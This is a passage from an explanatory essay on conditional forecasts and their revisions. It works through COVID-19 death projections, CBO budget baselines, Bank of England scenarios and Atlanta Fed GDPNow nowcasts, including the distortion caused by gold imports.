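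The conditional forecasts in the formula had hardly moved, but the probability of strict distancing, which had been uncertain, was now nearly 1. The commentators had compared the forecast toll under one policy with that under another and called the difference a revision.

The forecast of 20,000 deaths was still wrong. Britain recorded about 40,000 by the end of June 2020, and the lockdown had lasted for most of that time. Ferguson can't attribute this error to an unmet condition, so it counts against the forecast in a way that the error in the 510,000 forecast does not.

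### Forecasts that prompt a response

The figure of 510,000 probably helped bring about the lockdown that prevented it. Lauer and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a challenge that sets infectious disease apart from weather. As Reich puts it, weather forecasts don't affect the weather. If a forecast of an outbreak leads a health department to stop the outbreak, the forecast will look wrong even though the department succeeded.

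One of Reich's examples is the US troops sent to Liberia during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. That September, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases by the following January, including unreported ones, if the response did not improve. The whole epidemic had about 28,600 recorded cases. The response did improve, but it's hard to say how much of the gap that explains. Cases in Liberia were falling before most of the American-built treatment centres opened, so the model probably also overestimated how fast cases would grow without a better response.

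A feedback loop can also make a forecast flip-flop. Take the 20,000 and 200,000 deaths again and suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of distancing equals the latest published toll divided by 200,000. Forecasters who ignore their own influence then go through this sequence:

| Published toll | Chance that people distance | Expected toll, published next |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 100% | 20,000 |
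| 20,000 | 10% | 182,000 |
| 182,000 | 91% | 36,200 |
| 36,200 | 18% | 167,420 |

Every revision crosses 100,000, and every one is a correct response to what people are doing. The swings slowly shrink, and the forecast approaches about 105,000. This is the only forecast that stays right after people react to it, because it leads to a 53% chance of distancing and so to an expected toll of 105,000. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions, mainly that people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. Finding it requires knowing how people will react, which is usually harder than forecasting the epidemic.

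The pair of conditional forecasts, "20,000 with distancing, 200,000 without", avoids the loop because its accuracy doesn't depend on how people respond to it. Lauer and colleagues therefore recommend publishing several forecasts under different interventions whenever the forecasts will guide the response. They also warn that such forecasts need intense scrutiny because they rest on strong assumptions about how well each intervention works.

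### Budget baselines

Governments publish conditional forecasts of their own finances. Australia's forward estimates, for example, show revenue and spending for the three years after the budget year, assuming existing policies continue.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumes in its baseline forecast that current law will generally stay in place. In August 2012 the law included large tax rises and spending cuts at the start of 2013, so the CBO forecast that the economy would shrink by 0.5% that year. It also forecast that the economy would grow by 1.7% if Congress cancelled most of these changes.

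Here the assumption alone determined whether the forecast showed a recession or growth. In early January 2013 Congress kept most of the tax cuts, and the economy grew that year. The CBO had not offered the baseline as a prediction, so the growth did not make it a bad one. Congress needs a fixed reference point for estimating what a bill would cost, and a baseline that anticipated the bill would be useless for that. A newspaper could have accurately called the baseline a warning about the law as written, but "CBO predicts recession" would have misled its readers.

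### The Bank of England's assumed path

The Bank of England's forecasts take four assumptions as given. Interest rates follow the path that financial markets imply, the government does what it has announced, the exchange rate follows a set formula, and energy prices follow the prices in futures contracts, which fix a price today for delivery later. According to Bernanke, these assumptions spare the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, from taking a public position on sensitive matters such as future rates. But they can also lead the committee to publish a forecast it doesn't expect to come true.

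Bernanke gives three recent examples. In February 2021 the Bank forecast high unemployment because it assumed that the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, would end on schedule. Most people correctly expected the government to extend the scheme, and unemployment fell.

In August 2022 the Bank of England forecast high inflation and a long recession, assuming that the government would do nothing about rapidly rising energy bills. In September the government announced a cap on household energy prices.

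The third example is the long recession that the Bank forecast in November 2022. Bernanke attributes this forecast largely to its assumption that interest rates would follow the market path, which was probably higher than the committee expected. This explanation is weaker than the other two, because rates roughly followed that path and no long recession occurred. Markets had expected the Bank's main rate to peak at about 5.25% in 2023, and it reached 5.25% that August. The error must therefore have come from elsewhere, probably in part from the assumption about gas prices, which fell much faster than futures prices had implied.

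Bernanke recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios, put less emphasis on the central forecast, and warn readers clearly when the committee disagrees with an assumption. He left open whether the committee should replace the market path with its own forecast of interest rates, as several other central banks do. He also wanted the Bank to drop its fan charts, which show a widening band of uncertainty around each forecast.

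The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations. Dhami and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the Bank still publishes a central projection, but only as one that most of the committee considers a reasonable baseline. The Bank has kept the fan charts for now, with widths based on past forecast errors, and the committee now describes the balance of risks in words.

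The war in the Middle East soon tested this. In February 2026 the Bank of England had projected inflation of 2.0% for the third quarter of that year. In April, after energy prices jumped, its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) projected 3.3%. For the longer term it gave three scenarios instead of a central projection, which Reuters (2026) described as a move away from a single forecast. Inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% in two of the scenarios and at over 6% in the third, in which energy prices stayed high for a long time.

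The central projection was back by July. The November report has one, along with two scenarios:

| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Inflation | Assumed interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| July central projection | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| November central projection | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| November, weaker demand | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| November, higher energy prices | 5.5% | 4.9% |

In July the Bank expected inflation to be almost at its 2% target by the end of 2027, and in November it expected double that. It attributes the revision to energy prices. The futures prices it uses in the forecast had risen by about 20% for oil and 65% for gas. The revision therefore came mostly from a changed assumption, like the one that raised the epidemic's expected toll from 38,000 to 128,000.

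The last column shows that all three November forecasts still use the same market path for interest rates after Bernanke's review. The Bank acknowledges that if any of them came true, the right policy would probably differ from that path. The 5.5% is therefore a forecast of inflation if energy prices surge and the Bank sets rates as if they hadn't. It helps show why the Bank would have to act, but it is a poor guide to what inflation would be. The Bank does now publish simulations of how rates might respond in each scenario, which is an improvement.

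The fan charts mix the two kinds of forecast. Their centre is the conditional forecast, which does not allow for its assumptions failing. Their width partly allows for this, because it is based on past errors, including those caused by failed assumptions.

### Can a conditional forecast be wrong?

A forecaster who attaches enough conditions can explain away any miss. For example, they can attribute an error in forecast deaths to people distancing more or less than assumed. Reich concedes that projections are harder to check against what happened than forecasts are. A critic could go further and say that a conditional forecast isn't a scientific claim, because no outcome can contradict it.

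A conditional forecast can be scored on the cases where its condition held, which Howerton and colleagues tried to do. Most rounds of the Hub combined a high and a low value for each of two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a new variant, to make four scenarios. Four to nine teams then projected weekly cases, hospitalisations and deaths for each scenario, 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

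Howerton and colleagues later compared the assumptions with what had happened. They first discarded every week after an unforeseen variant had come to account for at least half of US infections, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions about vaccines and variants had come closest to the truth, or two scenarios when they couldn't tell which was closer. They chose by the assumptions rather than by which projection fitted best. This matters because, with four projections to choose from, one will often be close by luck.

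They kept 31% of the combinations of scenario and week. In these, the 95% prediction intervals of the combined forecast contained the true number of deaths 78% of the time, and those of the typical single model did so about 42% of the time. Both figures should have been 95%, so the models were overconfident even when events roughly matched their assumptions. The combined forecast scored 39% to 58% better than a naive model that carried current levels forward, on a measure that rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses. It did worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, although those could use much more recent data.

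The projections were poor at predicting changes of direction. They got the trend right (rising, flat or falling) 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. They predicted only 24% of the rises, and for another 23% they showed a fall.

These results answer the strong form of the objection, because the Hub's forecasts could fail and often did. The clearest failure was on the Delta wave in 2021. The scenarios covered a range of transmissibility that included Delta's, but the projections missed both the timing and the size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast and people who became less cautious during the early summer lull. These causes don't excuse the forecast, because forecasters are predicting whatever they leave out of the stated condition, and they can be wrong about it.

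But the method has weaknesses. Howerton and colleagues found no good data on how far people had followed distancing rules, so they couldn't judge assumptions about distancing and treated every such scenario as realistic. They therefore couldn't have scored the condition in the example of 20,000 and 200,000 deaths. If they had selected scenarios perfectly, the chosen ones should have had the best scores, but they did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, a scenario further from the truth did as well or better, presumably because its errors cancelled out. The selection may also make the models look more accurate than they are, since weeks without an unforeseen variant are probably easier to forecast.

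Another method is to rerun the old model with the true values of its assumptions, so that any remaining error must come from the model or from the forecasters' judgement. Bernanke recommends this to the Bank of England, and Howerton and colleagues think it might measure their models' accuracy better than selecting weeks did. This method uses every forecast instead of 31% of them, but forecasters must keep the old model and data in working order without improving the model.

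Neither method can fully test a forecast whose condition never came close to being true, such as 510,000 deaths if nobody did anything, but some parts of the forecast can still be checked. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that about 0.9% of infected people would die, and antibody surveys in England later found almost exactly that rate for the first wave. No survey can check their estimate that 81% of the population would catch the virus if nobody changed their behaviour.

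## New data, new model, new assumptions: the US COVID-19 death projections of 2020

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, published its first projection of US COVID-19 deaths on 26 March 2020 and then updated it every few days. The White House coronavirus task force relied on it. Over six weeks, the projected toll for early August rose from 81,000 to 94,000, fell to 60,000, then rose to 134,000. New deaths, corrected counts, rebuilt models and changed assumptions all contributed, often in the same update.

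### A bell curve with a borrowed peak

Most epidemic models follow people as they move from susceptible to infected to recovered. IHME's first model left infections out and fitted a curve to each state's deaths:

D(t) = (p/2) × (1 + erf(α(t − β)))

D(t) is total deaths per person up to day t, p is the final total, α sets how steeply deaths rise, and β is the day on which daily deaths peak. The error function, erf, is a standard S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Under this formula, daily deaths follow a symmetric bell curve centred on β.

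Before daily deaths peak, a state's own deaths hardly constrain its final total, which made the logistic fits of March 2020 so unstable. IHME therefore based the timing of each state's peak on Wuhan, the only place that had passed its peak in daily deaths by 26 March. Wuhan's peak came 27 days after strict distancing began there. IHME assumed that distancing would bring each state to its peak on a similar schedule, adjusted for how early the state had acted. Its projections for the next few days depended more on the state's own deaths, and those for later weeks depended more on Wuhan.

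The first release, IHME's *New COVID-19 forecasts* (2020), assumed "continued and uninterrupted vigilance" by the public, hospitals and government. It also assumed that states without full distancing orders would adopt them within a week and that every state would keep them. The projection was therefore conditional, and CDC (2020), the US public health agency, described it that way. But President Trump used it as a prediction. According to the technology news site GeekWire, he cited it on 27 April when he said the country was probably heading for 60,000 or 70,000 deaths.

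If daily deaths follow a symmetric bell curve, half of all deaths occur before the peak, so the final toll is twice the cumulative toll at the peak. When US daily deaths peaked in mid-April, the country had recorded roughly 30,000 deaths, and IHME was projecting about 60,000 by August. But deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen, and by 4 August the toll was about 156,000.

### Nine projections for the same date

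IHME published other updates in between, but these nine show the main moves:

| Release | Projected deaths by early August | 95% interval | Revision | Interval includes 156,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 | | yes |
| 2 April | 93,531 | 39,966 to 177,866 | +12,417 | yes |
| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431 to 136,401 | −11,765 | no |
| 8 April | 60,415 | 31,221 to 126,703 | −21,351 | no |
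| 13 April | 68,841 | 30,188 to 175,965 | +8,426 | yes |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 | −8,533 | no |
| 22 April | 67,641 | 48,058 to 123,157 | +7,333 | no |
| 27 April | 74,073 | 56,563 to 130,666 | +6,432 | no |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 | +60,402 | yes |

The revisions of 2, 13 and 17 April were flip-flops, but a reader who wanted to know whether the toll would pass 100,000 saw only one reversal, on 4 May.

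### What caused each revision

The projection rose to 93,531 on 2 April mostly because IHME had eight more days of data on deaths. Its projection for New York rose from 10,243 to 16,261, which accounts for about half of the national increase. According to IHME's notes on the update, reprinted by the New Hampshire news site Manchester Ink Link, the model had not changed since the previous day, but it may have changed in the days before that.

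On 5 April IHME changed several things at once. IHME (2020) announced that daily deaths had peaked in seven regions of Italy and Spain as well as in Wuhan. The peaks in those regions had come sooner after distancing began than Wuhan's had, so the model now predicted earlier peaks in several US states. IHME also gave different distancing orders different weights, changed how it treated states with few deaths, and dropped a version of the model that had performed poorly in tests. Manchester Ink Link's *IHME COVID-19 model updated with improving forecasts, including for NH* reprints the full list, which doesn't include how much each change contributed.

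IHME described the national total as "fairly unchanged", but its state projections had changed a lot. Maddock, Featherstone and Featherstone, in *Analysis of the IHME COVID 19 Forecasting Model*, recorded the projections for 18 states from release to release. The projection for Texas fell from 6,392 deaths to 2,025 and California's fell from 5,068 to 1,783, while Massachusetts's rose from 2,381 to 8,254.

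Three days later the national projection fell by another quarter, to 60,415. Live Science reported that IHME attributed part of the drop to Spain and Italy, where deaths had not climbed as high as it had expected. Christopher Murray, IHME's director, credited the success of distancing. Ruth Etzioni, who builds disease models at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle, disagreed in *Giving Models and Modelers a Bad Name* (2020), arguing that revisions to the model probably drove the fall.

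Murray's explanation has a logical problem. The first projection had already assumed that every state would distance, so distancing could lower it only by working better or faster than IHME had assumed. The European peaks were some evidence that it did, but they came from other countries' epidemics and showed little about how well Americans were distancing.

On 17 April, IHME (2020) added mobile phone data showing that people in some states, especially in the South, had cut their movements earlier than the model had assumed. Projected deaths in Florida fell from 4,748 to 1,363. New York's rose from 14,542 to 21,812, at least partly because New York City had started counting people who had probably died of COVID-19 without being tested. The national total still fell by 8,533, so the projections for all states except New York must together have fallen by nearly 16,000.

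By then IHME had also relaxed its assumption of a single bell curve. In states with at least 18 days of data, it added together 13 bell curves with peaks two days apart (IHME's forecasting team, 2020, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*). The sum can have a flatter top than a single curve.

The increases of 22 and 27 April appear to have come from the data. IHME attributed "at least part" of the second increase to flatter and longer peaks than expected in many states and a slow fall in deaths afterwards. In Fox News' *Key COVID-19 model revises death toll higher*, Murray gave as another reason that several states had revised their counts to include probable deaths, for example in nursing homes. IHME didn't publish how much the new observations and the revised counts each raised the projection.

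### The jump of 4 May

The causes of the largest revision are also the hardest to separate. IHME (2020) replaced its curve-fitting model for the US with a hybrid that combined curve fitting with a transmission model, which could produce a resurgence of infections. It stopped assuming that distancing would last everywhere until the end of May, because it expected 31 states to have eased their rules by 11 May. It also used phone data showing that people were moving around more.

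Murray told reporters that projected deaths had risen because people were moving around more. Etzioni found another likely cause in the technical notes. IHME had increased the number of bell curves it added together to 29, so that projected deaths would fall less steeply after the peak. She thought this alone could explain much of the increase. She pointed to Washington State, where rules and movement had barely changed through April, but IHME had withdrawn its finding that the state could safely reopen in late May. Etzioni acknowledged that IHME's notes named both the new model and rising mobility as possible causes, though the headlines mentioned only mobility.

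The European projections allow a rough check. IHME had not yet applied the hybrid model to Europe, but its projections there rose on the same day, by 50% for the UK and by 10% to 23% for Italy, France, Spain and Germany. If new deaths and slower declines had raised the US projection of 27 April by 10% to 50%, it would have reached between 81,000 and 111,000. The hybrid model and the relaxed distancing would then account for roughly 40% to 90% of the actual increase. This estimate is crude because the countries were at different stages of their epidemics.

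To separate the effect of the hybrid model from that of the relaxed distancing, IHME would have had to run the new model with the old assumption as well and publish both results. It later moved in this direction. *My research team makes COVID-19 death projections* (Murray, 2020) describes the three scenarios IHME was publishing by July: one in which states kept relaxing their rules, one in which 95% of people wore masks, and one in which governments reimposed distancing once daily deaths reached eight per million people.

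Relaxed distancing can't explain all of the projection's error. On 29 April, the US toll passed 60,415, the figure projected on 8 April for August. Georgia, one of the first states to reopen, had let hair salons open only five days earlier, and people who die of COVID-19 usually do so several weeks after infection. The projection's main assumption was that distancing would continue, but the projection failed before reopening could have affected the toll.

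### How often the intervals failed

Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, tested IHME's forecasts of daily deaths in each state against the counts that Johns Hopkins University compiled. They checked how often the actual number fell within the 95% interval, without considering how the model worked. That interval should miss the actual number in about 5% of states on any day.

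For the first model, deaths fell outside the next-day prediction interval in 73% of states on 30 March, 67% on 31 March, 76% on 1 April and 51% on 2 April. The errors also changed direction. Most of the misses on 30 March were states with fewer deaths than the interval allowed, while most on 31 March were states with more. Forecasts made closer to the date were often no better. For 1 April, 43% of states fell within the interval issued three days ahead, but only 24% fell within the one issued the day before. This suggests that IHME was reacting to noise in the daily reports.

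From 5 April, IHME instead held back part of each state's data, tested how well the model predicted it, and used the errors to set the intervals. On the April dates that Marchant and colleagues could check, the next-day intervals contained the actual death counts for between 74% and 100% of states. But the intervals had become much wider, and the central forecasts were no more accurate than before and may have been slightly worse.

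After the update in early May, the intervals narrowed and again missed many states' death counts. On 2 May, only 45% of states were within the next-day interval, and the forecasts for the next three days did about as badly. Most of the misses were now states with fewer deaths than forecast. IHME had begun to smooth the death counts before fitting, and said it was interested in the trend rather than in single days. This partly excuses the misses, because an interval for a trend should be narrower than one for a noisy daily count. But Marchant and colleagues reply that a hospital has to cope with the actual number of patients, not an average over up to twenty days.

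The intervals for the August total failed differently, because their limits were too low. On 27 April the lower limit was 56,563, but more than 56,000 people had already died and about 2,000 more were dying each day, so the country passed that limit within a day or so. Five of the nine intervals in the table ended below the actual August toll, and the four that contained it were the four widest. These nine aren't independent tests, because they all concern the same outcome, but the pattern suggests that IHME was too confident for most of April.

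### The dispute

On 14 April, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) objected in *Caution Warranted* that the model has no epidemiological basis. It assumes that distancing works equally well everywhere, although China's restrictions were stricter than those of US states. It also resembles Farr's law, a nineteenth-century rule that epidemics rise and fall along a bell curve. A bell curve can't represent a second wave after restrictions end. In 1990, two epidemiologists used Farr's law to project about 200,000 US AIDS cases in total, a number the country passed within about two years.

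They also argue that the intervals, although wide, left out some of the largest sources of error, including unreliable death counts and the possibility that the curve had the wrong shape. They point to New York, where projected deaths rose from 10,243 to 15,546 in three days. They warn that people were reading the upper limits as the worst case, when those limits applied only if distancing worked as assumed. They conclude that the model might be reliable only for short-term projections.

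IHME replied that its projections were meant to be revised as new data arrived. Murray compared them to a hurricane forecast, which should reflect the latest data, and wrote that a model should change as often as new data and new insights appear. Theo Vos, another IHME professor, said in KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* that the changes were "well within the uncertainty bounds".

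IHME is right that revisions don't discredit a model. Etzioni told the same reporters that the constant changes showed the model was unreliable, but this is too strong, because a forecast that ignored the slow decline in deaths would have been worse. The first model also predicted the date of the national peak in daily deaths to within about a day. Maddock and colleagues found that its projections of cumulative US deaths were off by only 4% on average in the period they checked. This was partly because errors in different states cancelled out. Its average error for daily deaths was 15% nationally but 225% in Florida. Jewell and colleagues were willing to grant that the model was reliable in the short term, but this was true for the country and not for many of its states.

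Vos's defence was accurate when he made it. Each projection in the table up to 27 April lies within the interval published before it, but the 4 May projection of 134,475 is above the previous upper limit of 130,666. Staying within the interval is a weak test, because the interval has to cover everything that could still happen by August, and a few days' news should normally be a small part of that. If a forecaster's intervals are right, large revisions should on average leave the forecaster more certain. IHME's interval was 124,000 deaths wide on 26 March and 148,000 wide on 4 May, after almost six weeks of more data. A surprise can widen a sound interval too, so the widening alone is little evidence that the early intervals were wrong. But the surprise here was that deaths fell slowly after the peak, and the early intervals were mostly based on the assumption of a bell-shaped curve.

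IHME could also say that its April intervals applied only if distancing continued, and that this condition no longer held during the summer wave. That defence is at least partly fair for the August upper limits, but it doesn't cover the lower limit of 27 April or the next-day intervals that missed most states in March. IHME's case for its revisions would have been much stronger if its April intervals had stayed as wide as those of 2 April, which allowed for up to 178,000 deaths.

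## Tracing a revision to the data behind it: GDP nowcasts

For most of IHME's updates, outsiders could only guess how much each change had moved the death projection. Economists who nowcast GDP, the value of everything a country produces, use models that combine dozens of separate figures, and they can usually calculate, to a tenth of a percentage point, how much each new figure changed the estimate.

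### Why a nowcast changes

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of a quarter's growth about a month after the quarter ends. Several agencies publish most of the underlying data before then, on different days. *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times* (Higgins, 2025) gives the calendar for September 2025, when construction spending came out on the 2nd, foreign trade on the 4th, employment on the 5th, retail sales on the 16th and household spending on the 26th. The trade figures were for July, while the employment figures were for August.

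A nowcast combines published figures with model estimates of the missing ones. It changes when a published figure replaces one of those estimates or when an agency revises a figure it has already published.

Two features of the arithmetic make these changes look large. First, the US reports growth at an annual rate, which multiplies a quarterly change by about four, so a 0.5% fall in GDP over a quarter is reported as about −2%. Second, a surprise in the first month of a quarter can count three times if the model projects it forward to the other two months. Suppose monthly imports averaged 100 last quarter and jump to 110 in January. If they stay at 110, the new quarter's average is 10% higher, but if they drop back to 100 in February and stay there, it is only 3.3% higher. A nowcast made in February therefore depends on the model's forecast of imports for the rest of the quarter.

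### Surprise times weight

The New York Fed's nowcast comes from a *dynamic factor model*. This kind of model assumes that many economic series rise and fall together because a few hidden factors drive them all. With a single factor, the equation for each series is

y(t) = μ + λ·f(t) + e(t)

where y(t) is the series in month t, μ is its average, f(t) is the factor, λ measures how strongly this series responds to it, and e(t) is movement peculiar to the series. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, describe a version with 35 series, five factors and a slowly changing growth trend.

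Since the factors link all the series, the model has a prediction for every release before it comes out. The old nowcast already includes that prediction, so only the gap between the released figure and the prediction can move it. Economists call this gap the *news*. Marta Bańbura and Michele Modugno, then at the European Central Bank, showed how to split a revision into the effects of each piece of news:

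revision = sum of [weight × (released value − predicted value)] + effect of corrected old data + effect of re-estimated parameters

For a single release, the weight is the covariance between the model's error on GDP and its error on the release, divided by the variance of its error on the release. A series that often differs from the model's forecast for reasons unrelated to GDP therefore gets a small weight. When several releases arrive together, the model calculates their weights jointly to avoid counting the same information twice.

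Suppose, in an invented example, that the nowcast stands at 2.0% and three releases come out in one week:

| Release | Predicted | Released | News | Weight | Effect on nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs added | 150,000 | 170,000 | +20,000 | 0.004 per thousand | +0.08 |
| Growth in retail sales | 1.0% | 0.4% | −0.6 | 0.5 per point | −0.30 |
| Factory survey | 46 | 48 | +2 | 0.05 per point | +0.10 |

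The news adds up to −0.12 points. In the same week the statistics office revises down its figure for last month's retail sales, which lowers the nowcast by another 0.08 points. The model's parameters stay the same, so the new nowcast is 1.8%.

Retail sales grew, but they lowered the forecast because the model had predicted a larger rise. The factory survey's reading was 48, and a reading below 50 means that more firms report shrinking than growing. It still raised the forecast because the model had predicted 46. A reader who sees "sales rise" and "growth forecast cut" on the same day may wrongly suspect a mistake.

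Almuzara and colleagues applied this decomposition to the forecasts their model would have made in the past. From 2017 to 2019, corrected data caused 9% of the nowcast's movement, re-estimated parameters caused 6%, and news caused the remaining 85% or so. In 2021 and 2022, the share from re-estimated parameters rose to 19%, and the nowcast moved more than five times as much in an average quarter.

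The weights come from past data, so they can fail when a surprise is far outside the usual range. In mid-April 2020 the reconstructed nowcast for the second quarter was −16.4%. The 68% probability interval was only 6.5 points wide in April. Then the April employment figures were far below the model's prediction, and the nowcast dropped to −143.1%, although no economy can shrink by more than 100%. The final nowcast was about −36%, and the first official figure was −32.9%.

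The decomposition also depends on the model. Higgins describes a jump in imports, reported in September 2025, that raised the New York Fed's nowcast and lowered the trade component of GDPNow, the model he created at the Atlanta Fed. The New York Fed's factor model raised its estimate because imports tend to rise when the economy is doing well. GDPNow follows the official accounting, in which imports are subtracted.

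### The gold imports of early 2025

GDPNow forecasts 13 components of GDP and adds them up. It bases each component as far as possible on the monthly data that the Bureau of Economic Analysis will use, and fills in the missing months with a factor model. The Atlanta Fed (2025) published every nowcast for the first quarter of 2025, including those from a second version of the model that left out trade in gold:

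| Date | Main releases | GDPNow | Gold-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Factory survey, construction | 3.9% | |
| 19 February | Housing starts | 2.3% | |
| 28 February | Early trade figures, household spending | −1.5% | |
| 26 March | Factory orders | −1.8% | 0.2% |
| 28 March | Early trade figures, household spending | −2.8% | −0.5% |
| 1 April | Factory survey, construction | −3.7% | −1.4% |
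| 24 April | Home sales, factory orders | −2.5% | −0.4% |
| 29 April | Early trade figures | −2.7% | −1.5% |

The drop on 28 February drew a lot of attention because the nowcast went from growth to contraction overnight. Between 3 and 28 February, the nowcast fell by 5.4 points. Trade accounted for 3.3 of those points and consumer spending for 1.9.

The problem with trade involves how imports enter GDP, which is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If a household buys an imported car for $30,000, consumption rises by $30,000, but subtracting the import leaves GDP unchanged, as it should, because nobody in the US made the car. If the car is still at the dealer, it counts as inventory investment instead, with the same result.

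Gold bars bought as a store of wealth don't count as consumer spending, investment or government spending, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026). The bureau therefore leaves this gold out of imports and exports when it calculates GDP. GDPNow took its imports from the monthly trade data, which included the gold, so it subtracted the bars' value from GDP without having added it anywhere.

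Normally this hardly mattered, but owners were moving gold from foreign vaults to the US in case the government put tariffs on it. Pendered reports in *GDPNow* that gold imports rose from $13.2 billion in December to $32.6 billion in January, a rise that accounted for 60% of the increase in the goods trade deficit.

In a later article, the Atlanta Fed estimated how much gold imports could distort the nowcast. They averaged $29.1 billion a month in January and February. If they had stayed there in March, they would have been about $22.2 billion a month above the previous quarter's average, or $266 billion a year. That is about 0.9% of a $30 trillion economy, so it would lower quarterly growth by about 0.9 points, or 3.6 points at an annual rate. The actual gap between the two versions was around two points, partly because GDPNow doesn't rely entirely on the monthly trade data.

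The Atlanta Fed could not have made this correction on 28 February because the early trade report includes gold bars in the broad category "industrial supplies and materials". Separate figures for gold come out about a week later. Until then, the evidence was indirect, such as Swiss data showing that gold exports to the US rose from under $400 million a month in early 2024 to $17.2 billion in January 2025.

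The Atlanta Fed ran both versions side by side from 6 March and made the gold-adjusted one the standard on 30 April. This was an exception to its rule against changing the code while it is nowcasting a quarter (*GDPNow*, 2026). Pendered says it had made only one other exception, during the pandemic. Running both versions was a good approach because it let readers see how much of the change came from the model. IHME's readers couldn't see this when it replaced its model in May 2020.

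### Comparing the two versions with the official figure

On 30 April the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated first-quarter growth at −0.3%. It later revised this to −0.2%, −0.5% and, in September, −0.6%. The final GDPNow figure of −2.7% was 2.4 percentage points below that first estimate, and the gold-adjusted figure of −1.5% was 1.2 points below it.

The nowcast of 28 February, which many people distrusted, was closer to the first official figure than the one before it. It missed by 1.2 points, while the 2.3% nowcast of 19 February missed by 2.6. Gold imports distorted the nowcast, but other imports were also surging, and the nowcast needed to fall. Higgins finds that even the gold-adjusted model was unusually inaccurate from 31 January to 27 February, before the reversal.

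The contributions to growth, in percentage points, show where the final nowcasts went wrong. The official row uses the revised figures from September 2025:

| | Trade | Inventories | Everything else | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPNow, 29 April | −5.26 | 0.30 | 2.23 | −2.7% |
| Gold-adjusted, 29 April | −4.05 | 0.30 | 2.24 | −1.5% |
| Official | −4.68 | 2.58 | 1.45 | −0.6% |

The gold-adjusted version overestimated the trade component by about 0.6 points, and the other version underestimated it by about the same amount. Both made a much larger error on inventories, which they put about 2.3 points too low. The gold-adjusted version came closer on total growth partly because its error on trade offset some of its error on inventories.

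Higgins traces much of the inventory error to medicines. Companies imported huge amounts of them in March, also to get ahead of tariffs, but the Census Bureau's monthly data showed almost no increase in drug wholesalers' stocks. The Bureau of Economic Analysis used its judgement to raise these stocks by roughly $17 billion for that month. GDPNow uses no judgement, so it subtracted the imported medicines but left out most of the offsetting inventory entry, which this time did exist in the official accounts.

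All these nowcasts correctly predicted that GDP would shrink, but the decline was a misleading sign of recession. Consumer spending plus private investment in buildings, equipment and intellectual property grew by 1.9% in the quarter. Higgins considers this measure a better recession signal than GDP.

### The opposite error a year later

In January 2026 the same kind of problem pushed GDPNow in the other direction. investingLive's *Atlanta Fed Q4 GDPNow 5.4% vs 2.7% prior* (2026) reports that the nowcast for the fourth quarter of 2025 doubled between 5 and 8 January. Trade accounted for 2.3 points of the 2.7-point rise, based on figures for October alone, which a government shutdown had delayed.

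Cetina (2026), in *Is Atlanta Fed GDPNow broken again?*, found a likely cause. Americans were exporting large amounts of gold, silver, platinum and palladium, whose prices had soared. By then GDPNow left out the gold but still counted the other metals. Cetina warned that GDPNow was probably too high. Cetina also thought official GDP could be inflated, believing that the Bureau of Economic Analysis made no such adjustment for other metals. The warning about GDPNow was right, but the bureau did remove exports of silver bars held as investments from its estimate.

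The trade figures for later months reversed most of the jump. The Atlanta Fed's *Current and Past GDPNow Commentaries* (2026) show the nowcast falling to 4.2% on 29 January and 3.0% on 19 February, when trade was adding only 0.02 percentage points. The next day the bureau announced growth of 1.4%.

So the metals don't explain the final miss of 1.6 points. The shutdown is a better candidate. The bureau estimates that work left undone by furloughed federal employees took about 1.0 point off growth, while GDPNow still forecast that government spending would rise at 1.4%. Because the employees received back pay, the government's wage bill didn't fall. The bureau recorded the lost work as a temporary rise in the price of federal labour, which a model using spending data would probably miss. Economists in a Reuters survey also expected 3.0% growth on average, and their lowest forecast was 1.5%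 (investingLive, 2026).

The official figure then changed too. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) lowered it to 0.7% in March, and its *Charting the Economy* (2026) gives the April estimate as 0.5%.

### Later in 2026

The nowcast for the first quarter of 2026 fell from 3.1% in February to 1.2% in late April. The first official figure was 2.0%, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) has since raised to 2.5%. The last nowcast was slightly closer than the first one to the initial official figure but further from the revised figure, so two months of data had moved the forecast away from what now looks like the true value. For the third quarter, the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) page showed 3.6% on 8 October, close to the 3.4% in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau then revised its figure to 4.3% on 25 November.

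The fourth quarter has already produced a flip-flop. These are the nowcasts that the Atlanta Fed (2026) published between 25 November and 4 December, with some of the contributions to growth in points:

| Date | Main releases | Nowcast | Consumer spending | Equipment | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November | Household spending, factory orders | 2.9% | 1.44 | 0.81 | −0.54 |
| 27 November | Early trade and inventory figures | 1.9% | 1.43 | 1.35 | −1.95 |
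| 1 December | Factory survey, construction | 3.1% | 2.21 | 1.69 | −2.15 |
| 3 December | Services survey, car sales | 2.7% | 1.98 | 1.50 | −2.15 |
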